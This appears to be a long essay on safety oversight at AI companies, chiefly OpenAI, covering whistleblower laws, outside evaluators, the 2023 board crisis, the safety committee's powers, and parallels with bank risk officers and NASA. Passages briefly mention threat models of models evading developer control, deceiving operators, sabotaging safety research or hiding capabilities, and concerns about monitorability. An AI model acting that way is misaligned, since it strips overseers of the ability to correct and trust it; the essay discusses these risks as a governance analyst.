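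Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* notes that the details come from Aschenbrenner. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims. Both he and Balesni say they removed sensitive material from a document before showing it to an outsider. Two and a half years after Aschenbrenner left, OpenAI's staff still seem to have had no clear rule on whether removing such material was enough.

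In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that they had made this promise. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than a year's salary. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth.

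Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Even if the company never took back any equity, the threat probably led former staff to say less in public before May 2024 than they would have liked.

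Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff still at OpenAI who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence behind the accusation.

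In each of these disputed departures, the employer cited conduct other than the objection. Companies that want to remove a critic would do this, since few would admit to retaliation. But people who feel strongly enough to object may also be more likely to send angry emails or consult outsiders, and some will break a legitimate rule. Readers cannot tell from a list of cases which explanation applies, because both produce the same public record.

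### What the law protects

Suppose the reviewer shows her test results to an outside evaluator without permission, hoping the evaluator will support her request for four more weeks. The company finds out and fires her. Whether the law helps her depends mainly on whom she told.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing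 over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

The reviewer's job qualifies her for protection under SB 53, but the act would not protect her disclosure to an outside evaluator, who is not on its list of protected recipients. If she had sent the same results to the attorney general, she would have had a good chance of protection. The $20 billion harm she fears is large enough if the act covers that kind of harm, but a court would have to decide whether a 2 per cent chance of it is a substantial danger. She would not have to show that launching on Monday was illegal, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn*.

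An engineer who helped build a model might have no protection under SB 53, because assessing its risks is not part of the job. The act also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, but monthly updates are too slow when the objection is to a launch days away.

SB 53 could matter more to someone who had first objected inside the company. She would need to show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak and Balesni say they raised their concerns about monitorability with senior people. If they sued and a court accepted that those concerns qualified for protection, OpenAI might have to produce the evidence it has kept private. None of the three is known to have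 sued.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employee can report inside the company or to a public authority, and if the employer then penalizes her, it must prove that it had other grounds. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

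Showing a file to an evaluator in private is neither a report to a public authority nor a public disclosure. In an emergency, the reviewer might therefore have better protection if she published her results than if she showed them privately to one expert. This would not apply if the company had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the directive allows. Her report would also have to concern a breach of the AI Act, and the directive would probably not help her if she worked in San Francisco.

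The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover workers throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it does not appear to have become law. As introduced, it would protect people who tell regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers about dangers to public safety or about security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. A memo like Aschenbrenner's would fit the second category. The bill does not list outside evaluators either.

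| Law | Status | Protected if she tells | Protected if she shows the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, colleague able to investigate | No |
| Whistleblower Directive, for AI Act breaches (EU) | Applies since August 2026 | Company channel, public authority, sometimes the public | No, unless the evaluator runs the company's channel |
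| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Introduced in May 2025, apparently not passed | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, manager | No |

Lawmakers have a reason for leaving evaluators out, since a public authority has legal duties to protect what it receives, while anyone could set up a safety group and ask employees for secrets. Lawmakers could solve this by licensing certain evaluators to receive reports, which would come close to the independent expert body that *A Right to Warn* asked for.

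An attorney general can act on a report from an employee. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had already called the break-in a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Emails like the ones two employees sent to warn executives about monitoring could be important evidence in such a case.

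Federal law could also remove some existing protections. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. He said it would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, including duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. If the bill also cancelled SB 53's whistleblower clauses, the reviewer would lose her protection for reporting to the attorney general unless Congress replaced it.

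### Permission to talk to evaluators

No law protects the reviewer's conversation with an evaluator, so she needs her employer's permission. Anthropic gave its staff broad permission in October 2026, when it agreed to let METR's people work inside the company with "employee-like access". It told employees to share information with them, except for certain categories it thought had a high risk of leaking, such as model architectures. A reviewer at Anthropic could probably show METR her test results, but she could not show it a new design that made models harder to monitor, the development that most worried the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

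Companies have good reasons to protect their designs. A rival that learned of a more powerful but less monitorable technique might copy it, which would hurt both safety and the company's profits. The three researchers themselves say that The Information's story undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. The agreements OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its first assessment covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi noted that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own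 safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says they balance deep access with security and confidentiality.

The three former employees regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that, in his last week at OpenAI, he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer.

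Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's own project, which has "scoped rules of access". Apollo's assessors may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and formal conversations must be recorded. These rules protect an authorised employee from later being accused of using an unsanctioned channel. They also mean that OpenAI could find out what she said, so an employee with an awkward objection might still prefer to keep it to herself.

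By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the promised access and had interpreted the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the outcome during talks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

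Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to judge how serious the restriction is. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Meinke could complain openly and keep his job because he does not work for OpenAI. An OpenAI employee who thought Apollo was seeing too little would have to raise it internally, as Korbak says he did when METR was negotiating its access in the summer.

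## Whether boards and safety committees can hold a decision

An employee whose managers reject her objection may hope that the board will take her side. OpenAI's board can reverse executives' decisions and replace an executive who refuses to comply. But a board that does this also needs enough support from staff, investors and business partners to stay in charge. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal right to remove Sam Altman, but it lost control of the company within five days of doing so.

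### The removal of Sam Altman

Altman himself had described the board's powers to senators six months earlier, in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*. He said that a non-profit fully controlled OpenAI's business, and that every director had a duty to further its mission of safe and broadly beneficial artificial general intelligence. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no board seat.

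Two of the six directors, Altman and Greg Brockman, were running the company. On 17 November the other four, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public almost no further explanation.

Much more came out under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, accuses Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At other directors' request, he had put together a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In the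 *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, he confirmed that he sent it only to the independent directors.

Other witnesses described similar behaviour. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley said that the non-profit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

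Altman rejected this picture of him, testifying that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). None of the witnesses was neutral. Sutskever runs a competing company, but he also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he was testifying against his own financial interest.

### Why the board could not hold its decision

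Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that OpenAI's directors never explained to him why they had fired Altman. He called their conduct "amateur city", according to The American Bazaar, and said he had been very worried that staff would leave in large numbers. He helped Altman return, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI who wanted to come.

That offer made it easy for staff to threaten to leave. Particle News' *Musk and Altman trade new blows* reports that roughly 738 made the threat, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports more than 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, and many had expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion.

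Not everyone who signed was loyal to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", she said, according to a news report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Sutskever gave much the same reason for reversing his own decision, saying he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

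With motives like these, a few hundred committed supporters can produce a nearly unanimous letter. Suppose that 200 of the 770 employees want Altman back. Another 300 would sign once they saw 150 names, because they would then expect the company to collapse without him, and 250 more would sign once they saw 450. The letter ends up with 750 names, although only 200 people wanted Altman back for his own sake. But if the board had published its evidence and persuaded 100 of those 200 not to sign, the letter would have stopped at 100 names.

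Going by these numbers, which are invented, the board's silence may have hurt it as much as its lack of allies did. The board had a long document from a respected co-founder but showed it only to a small circle. Murati had supplied some of the evidence, and according to the summary of her deposition, she privately supported Altman's removal while also talking to him about coming back. The decision might have survived if she and Sutskever had defended it to the staff on the first day. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the board was inexperienced.

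Altman was better prepared, or at least acted faster. He set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to a New Yorker investigation that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. If most of the researchers moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same models under a board with no duty to put OpenAI's mission first. The New York Times reported that Toner told OpenAI's executives during the crisis that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of the charter, but destroying the company would have made AI safer only if the staff had scattered or stopped building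 models, and Microsoft had already offered to keep them together.

The directors also explored a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea and that other directors were more supportive. In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had arranged the call with Anthropic or that the other directors had favoured a merger. The talks soon collapsed, and the directors lost any chance of finding an ally large enough to rival Microsoft.

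Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors. While the outcome was still uncertain, Nadella had signalled that Microsoft would have a bigger part in governing OpenAI, as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July.

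### How far safety was the cause

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" but out of a loss of trust between the board and Altman. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

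OpenAI never released a full report on the review, and according to the New Yorker there may not be a written one. Altman told the magazine he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Outsiders have seen the review's conclusions but not the evidence, and the people who published those conclusions had just agreed to keep Altman.

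Toner's account agrees with the summary on one point, since she has denied that any technical advance frightened the directors, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that it learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She and Altman also had a personal quarrel over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board.

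But several of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. According to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also claimed at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one.

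Molo put this claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer, who was paid $1,500 an hour, was giving his opinion on facts he had been asked to assume, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did it. The answer is still sensible, because a board that never hears that a review was skipped cannot decide whether skipping it was dangerous.

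The directors seem to have cared so much about Altman's honesty because they were concerned about safety. Sutskever testified that the conduct he described was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe artificial general intelligence. Sutskever had earlier told colleagues that he did not think Altman should have his "finger on the button", according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025).

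However, none of the four is known to have been trying to stop a particular launch or training run. If they had ordered a four-week delay and Altman had obeyed, there would probably have been no letter, no offer from Microsoft and no crisis. The episode is strong evidence that OpenAI's board could not remove a popular chief executive without explaining itself, but much weaker evidence about smaller decisions, such as a delay.

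The earlier example gives a rough idea of the difference. A four-week delay was worth $300 million to everyone together. If ordering it carried some risk of destroying a company worth $86 billion, the delay would be worth ordering only if that risk was below

300 / 86,000 = 0.35 per cent.

The true risk is probably lower than that for an ordinary delay, since few people resign over a four-week delay, but it is far higher for removing a chief executive who ignores the order. A chief executive who knows this may be tempted to ignore the order, so the power to delay a launch depends partly on the board's power to remove him.

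### A committee that can stop a launch

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member, and at first it could only make recommendations. Its other members included directors and five senior employees. The newsletter Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of those five, the chief scientist and the head of security, were still in the same or similar jobs.

In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) lists its members as Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who became chair; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Only D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman.

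The attorneys general of Delaware and California put the committee's powers on a firmer footing a year later. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit, and it needed both officials not to object. It had first proposed to end the non-profit's control altogether. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out what OpenAI agreed to instead:

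- The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee belongs to the non-profit and has "an effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
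- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors receive.

Review by Kolter's committee is binding. The committee needs neither the chief executive's consent nor proof that a model has crossed a threshold. The reviewer who wants four more weeks but has no failed test to justify them could in principle get them from the committee on her judgement alone.

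The agreements give staff no right to take an objection to the committee. The committee also depends on the company for most of what it knows. Its chair is entitled to see what the company's directors see, but the complaint in 2023 was that management withheld information from the directors themselves. In July 2026, nobody could have told the committee what OpenAI's models were doing to Hugging Face, because nobody was monitoring the models.

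The duty to consider only the mission also leaves room for argument. The mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director who thinks a new model will help millions of people could sincerely vote to launch it. The non-profit also has money at stake. One of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that the non-profit's share of the company was worth an estimated $200 billion. At that value, a delay that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost the non-profit $2 billion on paper.

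The New Yorker found in April 2026 that all but one of the directors of OpenAI's non-profit also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to add a second director who served only on the non-profit's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on where their duties lie, but this probably does little to help someone who approved a launch schedule as a company director judge it impartially as a director of the non-profit.

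Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, argues that the new directors are pressing OpenAI harder than the old ones did to deliver returns for investors. This is a columnist's opinion, but OpenAI's plan to go public makes it plausible. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after the crisis did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left.

### Has the committee ever said no?

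Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether its safety committee has ever halted or changed a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has since paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not credited the committee with either decision.

Critics take the silence as a sign of weakness. When the attorneys general announced their agreements, the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the non-profit's control illusory because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The old board did try to do so in 2023, but it failed, so the attempt hardly counts against his point.

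A strong safety committee might have no record of refusals. If executives expect it to block a launch, they will fix the model or move the date before they ask, and the committee will approve everything. A weak committee would also approve everything. To tell them apart, someone would need to compare executives' plans before and after each meeting, or find a case in which the committee refused and the executives gave way.

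Board records are not always reliable. According to the New Yorker, Holden Karnofsky, an earlier OpenAI director, voted against the company's original for-profit structure because he thought it undervalued the non-profit. A lawyer warned that his dissent might invite further investigation, and the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

The committee might not survive a refusal, but the conditions agreed in 2025 would make a repeat of November 2023 somewhat harder. OpenAI must warn California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, so investors could not get the committee abolished over a weekend without the attorney general finding out. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about what it means.

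But nothing in the agreement protects the committee's members from being replaced. OpenAI could leave all the committee's powers in place and appoint a more agreeable chair. Roughly the same thing happened to the board in 2023, when its directors changed after Altman returned but it kept the same legal powers.

Staff support may matter more than the wording of the rules. In 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI was prepared to leave for Microsoft, and three years later 394 of its employees signed a letter asking for the means to slow down. A committee that delayed a launch today might find more support among staff than Toner and McCauley did, especially if it published its reasons the same day.

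### The India test and the Midas complaint

A safety board's authority to approve releases does not help if somebody releases a model without asking. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new systems before the public used them. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the New Yorker's account, relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

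According to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*, Microsoft at first denied that the test had taken place, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. According to the New Yorker passages that Zvi quotes, McCauley learned about the test only when a staff member stopped her on her way out of a board meeting to ask about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the episode among the red flags that led the board to remove Altman.

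No harm to users in India has come to light, and it was Microsoft that decided to go ahead. Altman did not inform the directors, so they could not complain to Microsoft or ask how the joint board would prevent a second breach. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the missing review "was kind of completely ignored".

A dispute over a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is about who interprets the rules. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk High, a first for one of its models. The Midas Project, a watchdog, then accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, which it must follow under California's SB 53. The framework required safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards in place.

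OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and said its Safety Advisory Group had agreed. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as a proxy.

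Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model, not in the safety report that came out with it. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating.

Both sides could be acting in good faith, and OpenAI may be right about the model. But the company wrote the rule, decided what it meant, chose the tests and had its own advisory group check the result. When a rule is unclear and the evidence is indirect, whoever interprets the rule has most of the power. The Safety and Security Committee could have settled the matter without interpreting the rule, because it has the authority to require safeguards beyond those tied to the thresholds. It is not known whether anyone asked it to.

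### To whom the head of safety reports

The head of safety is best placed to bring such a question to the committee, but at OpenAI she has several bosses above her. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an AI Datum Point newsletter article critical of the change. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, presumably reports to Glaese.

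If so, two people sit between Jain and the chief executive, and both are responsible for producing new models. In the memo on the merger, as quoted in the newsletter, Chen wrote that demands on safety were growing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Under the guidelines that OpenAI published in September, the head of safety can veto a frontier training run. Jain could therefore veto a run that her boss's boss wants, and he could then help decide her pay.

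Four people who worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team told the New Yorker that the team got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a fifth. Jan Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because, she said, the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI denies that it kept better hardware for profitable work. Leike was asking for chips from an executive who also had products to ship, and he could appeal her decision only to Altman.

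OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, has repeatedly changed leadership or structure. The table is based on reporting by Obsolete and on TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

| Date | Change to the Preparedness team |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves its head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over |
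| Spring 2025 | Candela moves to healthcare; OpenAI spreads the work across several teams and puts safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro arrives from Anthropic to run Preparedness |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, leaves; safety merges with research |
| End of July 2026 | Separate leaders take over biological and cyber risk; Scandinaro moves to studying AI that improves itself |

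The Financial Times described the last of these changes as the end of the team. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for each kind of risk all report to Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree on who does the work, and mainly disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same person are still a team.

Replacing one team with separate specialists matters a little more than it may seem. A single person on the old team could have been expected to notice that a model was slightly worrying in three different ways, and that job now falls to Jain. But TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*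 quotes Brockman giving a similar reason, that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

Several reports linked the reorganisation to OpenAI's plan to go public. The timing fits, since Altman had been telling staff to drop side projects and the company called the change streamlining. But the change also came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which was reason enough to reorganise the safety staff. A few weeks later OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of its cyber capabilities, so the new arrangement still allowed caution, at least while the whole industry was watching.

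Frequent changes may do more damage than any one organizational structure. OpenAI's head of Preparedness changed three times in two years, and someone five months into the job has had little time to build the standing that makes a chief executive listen. One former employee told Obsolete that even from inside the company it was hard to know which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible.

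### Risk officers at banks

Banks have argued about reporting lines for longer than AI companies have, and the 2007-2008 financial crisis gave researchers a way to test them. A bank's chief risk officer has much the same problem as a head of safety, because she warns of losses that may never happen while the traders earn visible profits.

For *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of how much standing the risk function had at just over 70 large American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often the committee met.

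Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, smaller losses on their worst stock market days and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next year. Profits were also higher, so these banks do not seem to have reduced risk by giving up good business.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, examined reporting lines at 372 American banks. Where the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive, the bank's shares fell less in the crisis and its return on equity held up better. The usual signs of good governance, such as a large share of independent directors, made no clear difference or went with worse results. One explanation is that, before the crisis, independent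 directors had pressed banks to take the risks that shareholders wanted.

Neither study shows that a reporting line makes a bank safer, because cautious banks may be more likely to have their risk officers report directly to the board. Suppose that reporting lines have no effect on losses, and that 30 banks in 100 are cautious and lose 20 per cent in a crisis while the other 70 lose 40 per cent. If half of the cautious banks and a tenth of the others have a direct line to the board, the banks with a direct line still lose less on average, at 26 per cent compared with 36 per cent for those without one.

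Some evidence supports this suspicion. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again ten years later, which points to lasting differences in culture or business. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by using earlier values of the index and comparing each bank with itself over time. That removes the effect of differences that never change, but not the effect of a newly cautious chief executive who both promotes the risk officer and cuts the risks.

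Bank shareholders also suffer when a bank takes too much risk, so a board that listens to its risk officer is protecting its own investors. At an AI company, much of the harm would fall on people other than its shareholders, and the board might listen to the head of safety and still prefer to launch.

Even so, the measure of standing would be easy to apply to AI companies. Listed companies in the United States must publish the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three other best-paid executives. Anthropic is now listed and OpenAI plans to be, so anyone will be able to see whether a head of safety is among the executives named.

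### NASA's technical authority

NASA had an independent safety office for most of the time between its two space shuttle disasters, but the office did not help much. The evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers objected. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol manager told the vice-president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and the company withdrew its recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

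The presidential commission under William Rogers found that the officials who gave final approval had not known about the engineers' original recommendation. The objection never reached them, so they had not overridden it. The commission also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. It recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have no responsibility for running missions. NASA created one the same year.

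In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests, and Columbia broke up on its way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety office reported directly to NASA's leadership but lacked authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, whose funding depended on the programmes they were checking.

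The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. A shuttle manager who wanted to fly with a part that failed its specification would have to ask the authority for a waiver instead of granting it himself. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". That standard would have barred OpenAI from putting Glaese in charge of both research and safety.

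NASA gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists around the agency. Later it divided the role among engineering, safety and medical officials, many of them based at the centres, with a formal route for taking disagreements to the administrator. The funding stayed separate from the programmes, but the administrator, who cared about the schedule, made the final decision.

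The arrangement had a serious test in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overrode them. He argued that foam damage would threaten the shuttle but not the crew, who could wait on the space station for rescue, and that further delay would squeeze too many flights into the years before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor kept their votes on the record but did not appeal, because they accepted that the crew could shelter on the station.

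Discovery flew on 4 July and came back safely, though that does not prove that Griffin, the administrator, was right to go ahead. But everybody knew who had objected, what they feared and why he overruled them. Both objectors kept their jobs, and less than three years later one of them, Scolese, was running NASA as acting administrator.

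## Whether founder control protects or weakens safety review

Griffin could overrule his chief engineer and his head of safety, but the president of the United States could have dismissed Griffin. Nobody has that power over Mark Zuckerberg. He has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, so he would win a shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposed him. This is founder control, which means that founders can decide shareholder votes whatever share of the company they own.

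Founders usually get this power from a special class of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Anthropic has since joined them. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the company planned to insulate its founders from outside shareholders.

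A founder whom investors cannot remove can give the reviewer the four weeks she wants, even if the delay costs $100 million and every large investor complains. He can also read her memo, launch on Monday anyway and keep his job whatever happens.

Founder control can either protect or weaken safety review, because it replaces the investors' judgement with the founder's. Suppose a board chosen by investors would grant 30 per cent of reviewers' requests for delay. A founder who would grant 70 per cent improves reviewers' chances, and one who would grant 10 per cent worsens them. Founders may also listen less after years in which nobody could overrule them.

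### Studies of founders

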